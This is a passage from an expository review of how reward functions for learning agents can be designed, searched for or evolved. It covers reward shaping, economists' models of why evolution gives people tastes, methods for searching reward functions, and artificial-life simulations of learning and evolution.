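In a small foraging world, the two-part agents did better with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. The ordinary agent did better with more time, and at a planning depth of 11 it behaved optimally. In the board game Othello, a two-part agent at the deepest setting took nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary agent with the same settings. But the two-part agents scored higher when both kinds had equal time. Their reward was a weighted count of the pieces on the board, with the weights learned over 30,000 games.

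The two-part design did not always help. It performed poorly in one version of a taxi-driving task, where the planner had to learn how its world worked while the other part was learning which rewards to give it. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the planner's changing behaviour misled the part that chose the rewards.

Evolution searches for reward functions over many generations. Individuals with worse reward functions leave fewer descendants, and later generations inherit the result without having to search again. Weak mitigation may therefore be enough for natural selection to favor a reward function, even where an engineer with one program to build would do better to buy a faster computer.

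### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Engineers had been adding extra rewards to speed up learning for years before this work. The danger, as with the reward of 0.6 in the corridor, is that the agent collects the extra reward and neglects the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a way to rule this out, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to every step from a state s to a state s′:

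F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, but has to pay the gain back when it leaves. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero over an endless life, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward based on states and actions guarantees this in every environment.

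The guarantee also limits what shaping can repair. The bird that cannot remember where it has looked plans without any limit on depth, but in a faulty model. The cancellation works there just as it does in a correct model, so a potential defined on the bird's own states would take the same amount off every plan, and the bird would go on waiting at the old spot. The agent in front of the fan would keep pushing. The rewards that helped these agents did so by changing which plan was best in the agent's own model. Sorg and colleagues note that researchers use shaping to get an agent to its final behaviour quickly, whereas a forager of this kind does best if it never stops exploring.

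An exception is an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, which may never find the best policy for its reward. Suppose each cell in the corridor has a potential of 0.1 times its number. From cell 1, a three-step path that ends in cell 4 earns 0.29 in shaping reward, and one that begins with a step left earns at most 0.19. The agent therefore goes right, even though its plans still do not reach the food. Shaping can thus help an agent whose life or plans are too short for it to reach the best policy for its reward, but not one for which that policy is itself bad. Bratman and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of the search for optimal rewards, and cite earlier experiments in which the wider search did better.

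### Why people want food as well as children

Economists came to a similar argument by asking why people want anything besides descendants. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much a person wants it, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that for someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities in the world, a utility function based only on descendants would do strictly better than one that also gave weight to eating or sex. People lack this understanding, so a liking for food and sex can correct their mistakes.

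Their model contains a single decision. A person can eat some food or leave it, and "success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the person eats and q otherwise. The person receives an imperfect signal about each chance and turns it into an estimate. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of y in its own right. The person eats if

y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

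If y is zero, the person values only success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best for fitness only if eating and not eating are equally good, on average, in the cases where the person believes they are. The best y is positive if eating is better in those cases, and negative (a distaste for eating) if it is worse.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the person's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two options look equally good, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average, and the best y is 1/3. The success rate is 50% for a person who values only success, 52.5% for one who also likes eating, and 55.6% for one who values only success but knows q. Liking eating therefore closes a little under half of the gap between the first person and the third.

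Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust people's tastes much more easily than it can improve their beliefs. If people who like carrots slightly more leave more descendants, the liking spreads, however complicated the chemistry that makes carrots beneficial. Innate knowledge of that chemistry would require far more trial and error. They observe that a fairly complete grammar of a language fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. They also show that better rules for interpreting signals would not generally remove the need for tastes, because a single rule has to serve many situations, and one that makes the right correction in one situation will usually make the wrong correction in another.

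How strongly people like something need not reflect how much it contributes to fitness, because a taste only has to motivate behavior that their understanding wouldn't lead them to anyway. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship.

In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede derives that the value of spending a little more time on an activity equals the expected effect of that time on fitness. This seems to contradict the claim that a reward other than fitness can produce more fitness, but Borgstede uses "value" in a different sense. He means whatever a well-adapted animal behaves as if it were maximising, and makes no claim about what happens inside the animal. An animal with an imperfect understanding might behave as if it valued fitness because its actual tastes are for other things.

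### Dangers that cannot be learned

The same reasoning can account for fears that resist evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why many people fear snakes, even when told that a particular snake is harmless, while few fear mushrooms. They imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill.

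Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but people who eat one nearly always survive and learn to avoid them. People who cross the swamp safely learn nothing about the danger and keep crossing. Someone who crosses every day has about a 31% chance of dying within a year. Selection should therefore produce the strongest fear of dangers that people are likely to underestimate until it is too late, even if other dangers are greater.

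### How much a lifetime can teach

The economist Arthur Robson gives a different reason for the same tastes. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), he argued that a utility function lets individuals adapt quickly to risks whose probabilities they do not know. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The individual knows about local conditions, such as where to find food this week, but lacks the experience of many generations about which foods are good to eat. A utility function passes on that experience and leaves the daily decisions to the individual.

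Robson and Robalino argue that the owner cannot simply tell the manager to produce offspring and leave the rest to experience, because animals have too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie will choose B, the worse option, one time in three.

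More experience reduces the error only slowly. After ten tries at each option, the individual would still choose wrongly about 6% of the time, and would already have had about 30 offspring. An individual born with a preference for A doesn't make these mistakes. If only the offspring from the final choice count, the line born preferring A grows by a factor of 1.67 per generation, compared with 1.56 for the line that experiments once. If both lines started with equal numbers, the one born preferring A would be twice as large after ten generations.

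Even a perfect statistician would often choose B after one try at each option, so the mistake in this example does not come from poor reasoning. Robson's account therefore adds to that of Samuelson and Swinkels by showing that an agent can reason flawlessly and still need a taste for food, because its own life does not contain enough evidence. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

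Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, work out how strong an inherited taste should be. Suppose the best action is a number, such as how much fat to store for the winter. Past selection supplies one estimate of it, s, and the individual's own observations supply another, t. Let λ be the precision of the inherited estimate as a share of the total precision, and let fitness y fall with the square of the error. The best action x is then a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t. An individual who takes only t into account will choose it if its utility is

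U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

In an invented example where s is 10 kilograms, t is 6 kilograms and λ is 0.75, the best amount to store is 9 kilograms. The utility function leads to this amount by giving the inherited target three times the weight of fitness. If λ is only 0.1, the target gets about a ninth of the weight of fitness, and if the individual's own information is perfect, the target gets no weight.

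### Do proxies fade as agents improve?

All these accounts seem to predict that the more capable an agent is, the less it gains from a reward other than fitness. The planning experiments broadly agree. The advantage disappeared at a planning depth of eight steps in one experiment, and when the agent had more than 0.22 milliseconds per decision in the other. When Booth and colleagues repeated the thirsty-forager search with much longer practice, a fitness-based reward won. This also fits the prediction, although they changed other things as well.

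However, the choice of reward does not always matter less as ability increases. The bird that could not plan at all gained nothing from a better reward, so at low levels of ability, the choice matters more as ability increases. Better information can also call for a stronger taste. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case, which they regard as an exception, in which a person needs no taste when information about an option is relatively poor but needs a distaste when it is relatively good. In another of their examples, the person learns to judge one option perfectly, but the best utility for that option falls only to 2/3 because the person remains ignorant about the alternative.

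A more serious difficulty is that even a clever agent may find it hard to learn from fitness. In the simulations, a meal counts towards fitness at once and the agent notices it. Reproduction gives much poorer feedback. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. A person whose only reward came at births would have to connect each birth with an act nine months earlier, after dozens of similar acts that led to nothing. Even the number of births can be a misleading guide to fitness. As Borgstede points out, breeding early often lowers the survival of the young, so an animal that waits may end up with more grandchildren, some of them perhaps born after it dies.

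A greater ability to plan or calculate does not remove these obstacles. The unbounded agent in the original argument avoids them because it starts life with correct odds for every kind of world. It is therefore safer to tie the prediction to knowledge than to intelligence, and say that a taste becomes unnecessary where the individual knows more than past selection could build in. This can be true in one area of life and not in another. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. There is seldom a good reason to approach a bear, so ancestral experience is enough to guide the hiker. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker's own judgment of the current is a better guide than any inherited fear.

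A taste may persist even where it no longer helps. An unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward other than fitness, but if that reward leads to equally good behaviour, selection does not act against it. Harmful tastes should disappear eventually, though only over generations and only if the circumstances that make them harmful last. Rayo and Robson point to the modern fall in birth rates as incomes rose. People understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, yet they readily give up expected offspring for other things they want.

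## Methods for searching over reward functions

Natural selection tests reward functions on whole populations at once, while a researcher needs computing time for every test. No formula gives the fitness that a reward function will produce, so a search has to run several whole lifetimes of learning to score each candidate.

The number of candidate reward functions grows quickly with the number of situations they assign values to. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, giving 9⁴ = 6,561 reward functions. They removed those that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196. The box-opening world has seven combinations, so the same nine values would give almost 4.8 million reward functions. Agents that learn with neural networks took 3 to 11 minutes each to train. Running the full test with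 these agents, one at a time, would have taken between 108 and 397 days per learning algorithm, so Booth and colleagues cut the list to 107 reward functions.

Much of this effort goes into teaching each new agent what earlier agents already knew. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the same waste in searches for good learning settings, some of which avoid it by letting offspring inherit what their parents learned. In a search over reward functions, such inheritance would make the scores hard to interpret, since an agent might do well because of its inherited habits rather than its reward. The main alternatives to an exhaustive grid instead save effort by choosing candidates more cleverly or getting more information from each lifetime.

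### Breeding reward programs

A search by genetic programming, which breeds reward functions as small computer programs, works like this:

1. Create a population of random programs that take facts such as hunger and thirst as inputs and return a number.
2. Score each program by the average number of meals, as in a grid search.
3. Copy the better programs, with random changes or with parts swapped between them.
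4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many generations.

An invented example of such a program is

reward = −0.01 × hungry − 0.04 × thirsty

where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. It returns −0.05 for a forager that is hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for one that is only hungry, like the winner of the 2009 grid search. A random change might turn 0.04 into 0.037, a value missing from the grid, or replace "thirsty" with the agent's horizontal position.

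Niekum, whose evolved reward function produced more meals than the 2009 winner, also tested whether useless inputs would hinder the search. He gave the programs two or four extra inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and this slowed progress relatively little. It would slow a grid search much more, because a single extra input with five values turns four states into twenty and raises the number of reward functions from 9⁴ to 9²⁰.

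In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggest that a search might be particularly useful when agents can be born into different environments, when the environment changes during life, and when life is short. According to Langdon's genetic programming bibliography, the improvement in the thirsty forager's world was statistically significant but seemed slight when the world stayed the same, and was larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. This fits the argument that an inherited reward helps most where an individual has little chance to learn for itself.

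### Following the gradient

Genetic programming uses only the final score of each lifetime. A gradient contains more information, because it shows how a small change to each part of the reward function would raise or lower the score. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis estimate this gradient from a single agent's experience during its lifetime.

Their agents have a reward function that is a weighted sum of features, such as having just eaten or taking a neglected action. The agent plans a few steps ahead, which gives each action a score, and it chooses higher-scoring actions with higher probability. Planning therefore converts the weights into a policy, and the weights can be improved with a standard method for improving policies. After each step, the algorithm makes two updates:

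z ← βz + gradient of log(probability of the chosen action)

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

Here θ is the list of weights and r is the designer's own reward, such as 1 for a worm. The trace z records how much each weight contributed to recent choices, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older choices. The learning rate is α, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bird has to choose between a neglected corridor and one it has just searched. Its weight for neglected actions is zero, so it is equally likely to choose either. It picks the neglected corridor, which adds 0.5 to z, and eats a worm two steps later. If β is 0.9 and no other choice involved this weight, z has decayed to 0.405 by then. With α at 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to about 0.04, and the bird will choose a neglected corridor about 51% of the time. Thousands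 of such changes can produce a strong preference for neglected corridors without anyone testing a list of candidates.

The computation needed for each update grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum, which is better than all nearby reward functions but not necessarily the best one. They tested the method on the bird in the three-corridor world, starting with a reward only for eating, and found that it could improve the reward functions of agents that plan only a few steps ahead or have a faulty model of their world.

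*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) traces the effects of the reward function back through a record of experience to calculate a gradient of fitness for agents that face a range of tasks. In Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, the reward function also changes as the agents learn, in a simulation that resembles an ecosystem.

Unlike natural selection, the method of Sorg and colleagues requires the program that adjusts the weights to receive the designer's reward during the agent's life. It could not work with a measure such as the number of grandchildren, which may be known only after the agent is dead.

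### Learning a reward across many lifetimes

A planning agent responds to a new reward function immediately, but an agent that learns by trial and error responds gradually, as each reward changes its policy a little. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) traces these effects through the learning process. Each lifetime starts with a new agent that has a random policy and a randomly drawn task. The agent learns only from the reward function under test, while a separate program tracks the reward for the task. The program then calculates how a small change in the reward function would have altered the agent's policy after learning, and how that altered policy would have affected the task reward for the rest of the agent's life. Multiplying these two effects gives a meta-gradient, which is a gradient calculated through learning.

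An agent's lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in full. Zheng and colleagues trace a limited number and use a second neural network, the lifetime value function, to estimate how much task reward the agent will collect after those updates. Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next.

The reward function is also a neural network, with a memory of everything the agent has seen, done and earned in its life so far. Each life consists of many episodes, or separate attempts at the task. The memory let the reward network carry information about the value of objects from one episode to the next, which the agents could not do.

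In one world, the agent has to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward led agents to places they had not visited, then back to the goal once they had found it. Two standard curiosity rewards written by people tended to keep agents exploring after they had found the goal.

In another world, the agent can go to object A, B or C. At the start of each life, the program draws A's value between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged visits to B, encouraged the agent to try both A and C, and then favoured whichever was better. A first visit to A is worth zero on average, so an agent that considered only the current episode would go to C, for an average of 0.25. But an agent that has learned both values and picks the better one averages about 0.40 per episode, so it soon makes up what it lost by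 trying A.

Zheng and colleagues then put A, B and C in boxes that the agent could open only after collecting a key, which had no value itself. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. The learned reward encouraged agents to collect the key, and agents trained on it did nearly as well as possible. In a final world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the object the agent currently preferred turned negative. This made the agent's choices more random, and the agent adapted faster after the swap.

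Agents with a learned reward function learned faster than agents using the task reward or standard curiosity rewards, but the comparison is uneven because only the learned reward contained information from earlier lifetimes. A method that carried over a policy with a memory, instead of a reward function, did even better when the new agents had the same controls and learning algorithm, because its agents already knew how to move around, while those with a learned reward started from random behaviour.

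### Language models that write reward code

Large language models can write reward functions as code. The Eureka system writes a reward function, trains an agent with it and uses the results to write a better one. Motif builds rewards from a language model's feedback. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses language models to evolve a population of reward functions without a predefined task.

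Each member of the population pairs a reward function, written in Python, with a policy trained on it. In each generation, the system trains policies for the new reward functions and tests every policy on every reward function. A pair survives only if its policy does better on its own reward function than every other policy in the population, and better than random action. A surviving pair's policy is not trained further. A language model called the Planner uses the results to choose up to three survivors as parents for each new reward function and to describe what the new function should encourage. Another language model, the Mutator, writes the code.

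An invented population of three pairs shows how the rule works:

| Policy | Score on reward A | Score on reward B | Score on reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Trained on B | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Trained on C | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Random action | 12 | 15 | 5 |

Pair A survives, but pair B is eliminated because the policy trained on A's reward does better on B's reward than B's own policy does. Pair C is eliminated because the policy trained on its reward function did no better than random actions. In one run, a policy trained on a reward for arithmetic patterns of cards performed so well on other reward functions that it eliminated several specialists at once, and the Planner and Mutator later produced new specialists.

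Here, a reward function survives if a policy can learn it within the training allowed and no other policy in the population does better on it. Simulated animals don't have to eat or avoid danger to stay in the population. There is also no separate measure of fitness, such as meals eaten, so a reward for spinning in circles could survive on the same terms as a reward for finding food.

Bolouri and colleagues tested the system in a card world with no built-in task and in three physics simulations. One simulated cheetah learned to run backwards after the Planner specified a backward gallop, and others learned to crawl or jump. On a measure of how differently the policies performed across the reward functions, the final populations scored 0.38 with the Planner and 0.22 without it. But each system was measured on the reward functions it had written itself, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

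In a fairer comparison on ten new card tasks, a new policy learned to switch between 15 fixed policies from the final population. After 10,000 episodes, it won 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. Without the Planner, it won 53%. These figures don't account for the computation used to evolve the 15 policies, which is worthwhile only if people reuse them on enough tasks.

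### What a search is able to find

A search can find only the reward functions that its method can express. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) used a very small set of reward functions for the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle), and each region could have a reward of 0 or 1 while the ball was in it. This makes only eight reward functions, but comparing them all still meant training agents for up to 9 million steps on each.

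The search selected a reward for the ball being behind the opponent when the goal was to win. When the goal was to keep the ball in play, it selected a reward for every ball position except behind the agent. When the goal was to lose, it selected a reward of zero everywhere. An agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point, so this result is not evidence that the agent learned to lose. Several other reward functions did about as well, and the program broke ties at random.

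The inputs to a reward function matter as much as the values it can take. When Zheng and colleagues gave the reward network only the current step instead of the agent's whole history, performance fell sharply. A reward for unvisited places requires a record of which places the agent has visited. No search can find a reward function that responds to low energy or approaching danger if its inputs contain no information about either.

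A very large reward space creates the opposite problem. Sorg and colleagues proved that a reward function that can assign a separate number to every combination of observation and action can make a planning agent follow any policy based on its observations, even if the agent's model of the world is completely wrong. Such a reward function could amount to a list of instructions giving the right move for every square, in which case it would not describe what the agent likes.

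Python code can express almost any reward function, but the language model determines which ones a search tries. In the card world, Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats with three versions of Google's Gemini, keeping the worlds and the rule for survival the same. All three produced reward functions that agents could learn almost perfectly, but the final population had a diversity score of 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, more than twice the score with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

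### Rewards that suit only one learner

A search also tunes its reward function to the agents it uses for testing. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it performs better than some alternative with the learners used to choose it but worse than that alternative across a wider range of learners. They first found that changing the discount factor changed how the reward functions ranked in the thirsty forager's world. They then compared the shortened list of reward functions across four learning algorithms: table-based Q-learning, a neural-network version of it (DDQN), and two methods that adjust a policy directly (A2C and PPO).

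One reward function gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1.0 for being neither. During a million steps of training with this function, DDQN agents ate an average of 232,055 meals, while A2C agents ate 107. Booth and colleagues had chosen this case because the difference was so large, so they repeated the experiment with 30 new agents per algorithm. The gap shrank but remained, with the true average estimated at between about 95,000 and 183,000 meals for DDQN and below about 59,000 for A2C.

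The rankings of all the reward functions under A2C and PPO agreed somewhat, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. Part of this disagreement may be noise, since each score was an average over only ten agents and random errors push tau towards zero.

People who design rewards by trial and error overfit them too. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected another function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant rejected a reward function that produced about 138,000 meals with DDQN and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

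Zheng and colleagues had earlier obtained a more encouraging result in the world with objects A, B and C. They trained a reward function using agents that adjust a policy directly, and it also helped agents that used Q-learning, agents whose controls were reversed and agents that could move diagonally. The rival method that carried over a policy did badly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to their reward function responding to changes in the agent's situation rather than to the actions that cause them.

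The two results are compatible because a reward can be useful to a new learner without being the best one for it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a learned reward was still useful to a different learner, while Booth and colleagues tested whether the best reward for one learner was still the best for another. The experiments also covered different tasks, and the reward network's memory supplied information that the Q-learning agents would otherwise have lacked. Habitats does not help settle how common overfitting is, because it uses a fixed learning procedure in each world.

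Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward function and the learning settings together, instead of fixing the reward first and then tuning everything else. Animals inherit both their preferences and their ways of learning, so natural selection has always acted on the two together.

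## Selection by birth and death instead of a score

Natural selection works without computing a score. In most of the searches so far, a program counted each agent's meals and selected which reward functions to keep. A program that simulates an ecosystem only enforces physical rules, such as how much energy a plant contains and how much a birth takes from the parent. Agents that find enough food survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit their genes with random mutations. Fitness is then implicit, in that a reward function spreads if its carriers leave more descendants than other agents do.

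### What changes without a score

Moulin-Frier (2023) points out that most work on evolving neural networks selects agents by how much reward they collect and resets the world after each generation. Suppose a program runs 100 agents for a fixed time, ranks them by meals, and copies the top 20 into the next generation. The population cannot die out, because there is always a top 20, even if all 100 agents perform badly. With implicit fitness, the population can die out, because every birth needs a living parent with energy to spare.

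The value of a trait also depends on which other agents are alive. In a hypothetical example, browsers prefer the nearest plant and rangers prefer to walk to fresh patches. With 50 agents in the world, a browser gains a net 2 units of energy per step and a ranger gains 1, so browsers breed faster. As browsers multiply, the world fills up, and by 200 agents most of the nearby plants are gone. A browser now loses a net 0.5 units per step, while a ranger still gains 0.2.

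Selection by birth and death complicates the definition of an optimal reward function, which averages fitness over a fixed distribution of environments. In an ecosystem, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, so every birth and death changes it, and no single reward function may stay best. Researchers can observe which reward functions spread in a particular population, how fast its members are born and die, and how long it lasts.

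Offspring come too rarely to guide an agent's learning, but its senses constantly supply information, which shows only very indirectly how well the agent is doing. *Learning and evolution*, a 1999 review by Nolfi and Floreano, suggests that evolution may be able to turn this sensory information into a learning signal that the agent generates itself.

### Ackley and Littman's world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether an agent could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their work belongs to artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in simulation. *Genetic algorithms and artificial life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1994) describes how researchers in that field used simulated evolution both to model ecosystems and to study how learning and evolution interact.

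The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. The original chapter left out many of the settings, so in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with their own settings and published the code. Their grid is 100 by 100 squares. A move uses 0.3 units of energy, and a plant restores up to 100, which is also the most an agent can store. A full agent can therefore make about 333 moves without eating. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 when it does.

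An agent dies when its energy or its health reaches zero. It loses a tenth of its full health each time a carnivore attacks it or it walks into a wall. Carnivores can see six squares and agents only four, so a carnivore can start a chase before its prey sees it. An agent in a tree is invisible to carnivores, but it can't eat until it climbs down.

Each agent has two small neural networks, which both receive what the agent senses. The action network chooses a move. The evaluation network produces one number for how good the current situation is. An agent inherits the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network changes during its life. After each move, the learning signal is

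signal = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

A positive signal makes the agent more likely to repeat the move in that situation, and a negative signal makes it less likely. The agent repeats this training up to 20 times, stopping early once it produces the good move again or replaces the bad one.

Suppose an evaluation network gives a positive weight only to plants. In the rebuilt world, a plant four squares away produces an input of 0.5, which rises to 0.67, 0.83 and 1 as the agent approaches. Each step towards the plant raises the evaluation, so the agent learns to approach plants. But eating the plant removes it from view, which lowers the evaluation. Unless the network also gives enough weight to the rise in energy, the agent will learn to approach plants without eating them.

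Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as maximising its expected survival, but the learning rule contains only the change in evaluation. Survival affects which evaluation networks get copied, and an agent with a bad evaluation network will learn to behave badly.

### Evolution, learning or both

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that did only one of these, agents with fixed random networks, and agents that moved at random. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests.

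Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison 4,000 times for each kind of agent. They stopped each run when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2% |

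The top two ranked in the same order as in the original, but adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Selection needs many generations to improve anything, and 2,000 steps allow few, so these runs are much better evidence about learning than about evolved rewards.

The agents' design made a bigger difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also built agents that used short lists of graded if-then rules instead of neural networks. Populations of these agents lasted 1,277 steps on average with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone, which is longer than the neural-network agents lasted with both.

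Over longer periods, evolution should find a good evaluation before it finds good behaviour, because fewer weights have to be right. To value plants in all four directions, the evaluation network needs four positive weights. The action network encodes the four directions with two outputs, so approaching plants takes eight weights with the right combination of signs. If each sign were a coin toss, a random evaluation network would have all four right one time in 16, and a random action network all eight right one time in 256. Once the evaluation is right, learning can set the action network's eight weights.

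### When good behaviour becomes innate

Ackley and Littman then followed one well-adapted population for more than 3 million steps, far beyond the original time limit. They attributed its long success and eventual extinction to two effects.

The first is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Agents that value plants learn to approach them, which keeps them alive. But a newborn may starve before it has learned, so a mutation that makes agents approach plants from birth helps them survive. Over many generations, selection can make a behaviour innate that earlier agents had to learn, even though no agent passes on what it has learned.

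The second is shielding, in which good inborn behaviour weakens natural selection on the evaluation that originally taught it. Suppose an agent flees carnivores from birth but has a mutated evaluation network that rates them as good. Because it stays away from carnivores, it seldom has a chance to learn the wrong lesson, so it survives and passes on the bad evaluation. Such mutations can build up with little effect on survival, but they become dangerous if the agents begin to learn from them.

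Because of shielding, an animal's evolved rewards may not reflect its current needs. A reward may have been useful when selection produced it but have drifted since, because something else now serves the same function. The evidence for this sequence comes from a single long-lived population, though, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave it to future work to test whether the two effects appear in their rule-based agents.

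Learning can also help bad genes survive. In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), evolution alone led to extinction, while a population that could also learn acquired the skills it needed to survive. But learning hid the differences between well-adapted and badly adapted agents. If every agent can learn to find food, those born with better habits have less of a survival advantage.

### Primary or secondary reward?

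Singh and colleagues object that Ackley and Littman evolved secondary reward, not primary reward. The objection may seem odd, because the evaluation network is inborn and a secondary reward is normally learned. But the network does the job that a learned value function does in other agents. Many reinforcement-learning methods use the learning signal

r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the learned value of a state. With the reward r set to zero and the discount factor γ to 1, this is the signal that Ackley and Littman's agents learn from, with the inherited evaluation in place of V. It is also the potential-based shaping reward of Ng and colleagues, but with no main reward for it to supplement.

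A forager with a primary reward for eating can learn that the squares near food are valuable, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents inherit that evaluation. They also learn only from the latest change in evaluation, so they cannot discover that an unpleasant step leads to something good later. If hiding in a tree lowers the evaluation, they will learn to avoid trees, even when hiding in one would save their lives.

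The objection limits what their experiment shows about the origin of primary rewards. The experiment still shows that selection by birth and death can shape the signal agents learn from, without anyone computing a fitness score.

### Robots that exchange genes

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and Stefan Elfwing applied the idea to small wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents. Elfwing (2007) describes their method, embodied evolution, in which evaluation, selection and reproduction happen through cooperation and competition among the robots, without human intervention. Robots suit this method because, like animals, they have to preserve themselves and reproduce. A Cyber Rodent has to find battery packs to recharge. To reproduce, it has to approach another robot and exchange genes, which are software, over infrared.

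The researchers still wrote the most important rewards. Uchibe and Doya chose fixed rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions. Evolution set additional rewards for seeing a battery pack or another robot, and these came to encourage the robots to approach both. Elfwing and his colleagues fixed the rewards for capturing batteries and mating, and evolved shaping rewards along with learning settings such as the discount factor.

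These experiments therefore tested whether evolution can find rewards for the steps that lead to recharging and mating. They could not test whether evolution would make energy or mating rewarding, because the robots were rewarded for both from the start. Kanagawa and Doya's later simulations of whole populations leave more of the basic rewards to evolution.

### How the fitness function and discount factor shape a reward

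The effect of fitness on an evolved reward is hard to study if nobody can set the fitness function. In *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Damoulas (2004) used a computed score instead and varied it. He uses "valency" to mean how good or bad an action's effects are. His agents have one or two drives, or internal needs, that their actions affect. In some versions, they also lose energy over time.

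He compared three models. The first evolves a list of rewards, which the agent uses to learn the value of its actions by Q-learning. The second replaces the list with an evolved neural network that computes the reward. The third evolves the values of the actions directly, and the agent does not learn during its life.

All three models produced correct valencies in a stable world. The evolved reward function depended strongly on the fitness function and the discount factor. In an invented example, if the score counts only whether an agent is alive at the end, a reward for keeping energy above a safe minimum is enough. If the score adds up the agent's energy at every step, selection will favour agents that are also rewarded for being full.

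To see why the discount factor matters, suppose an agent can rest, for a reward of 0.3 per step, or spend one step opening a box and the next eating from it, for a reward of 1. These are the values of its two options over those two steps:

| Discount factor | Rest twice | Open, then eat | Extra reward needed for opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | More than 0.16 |

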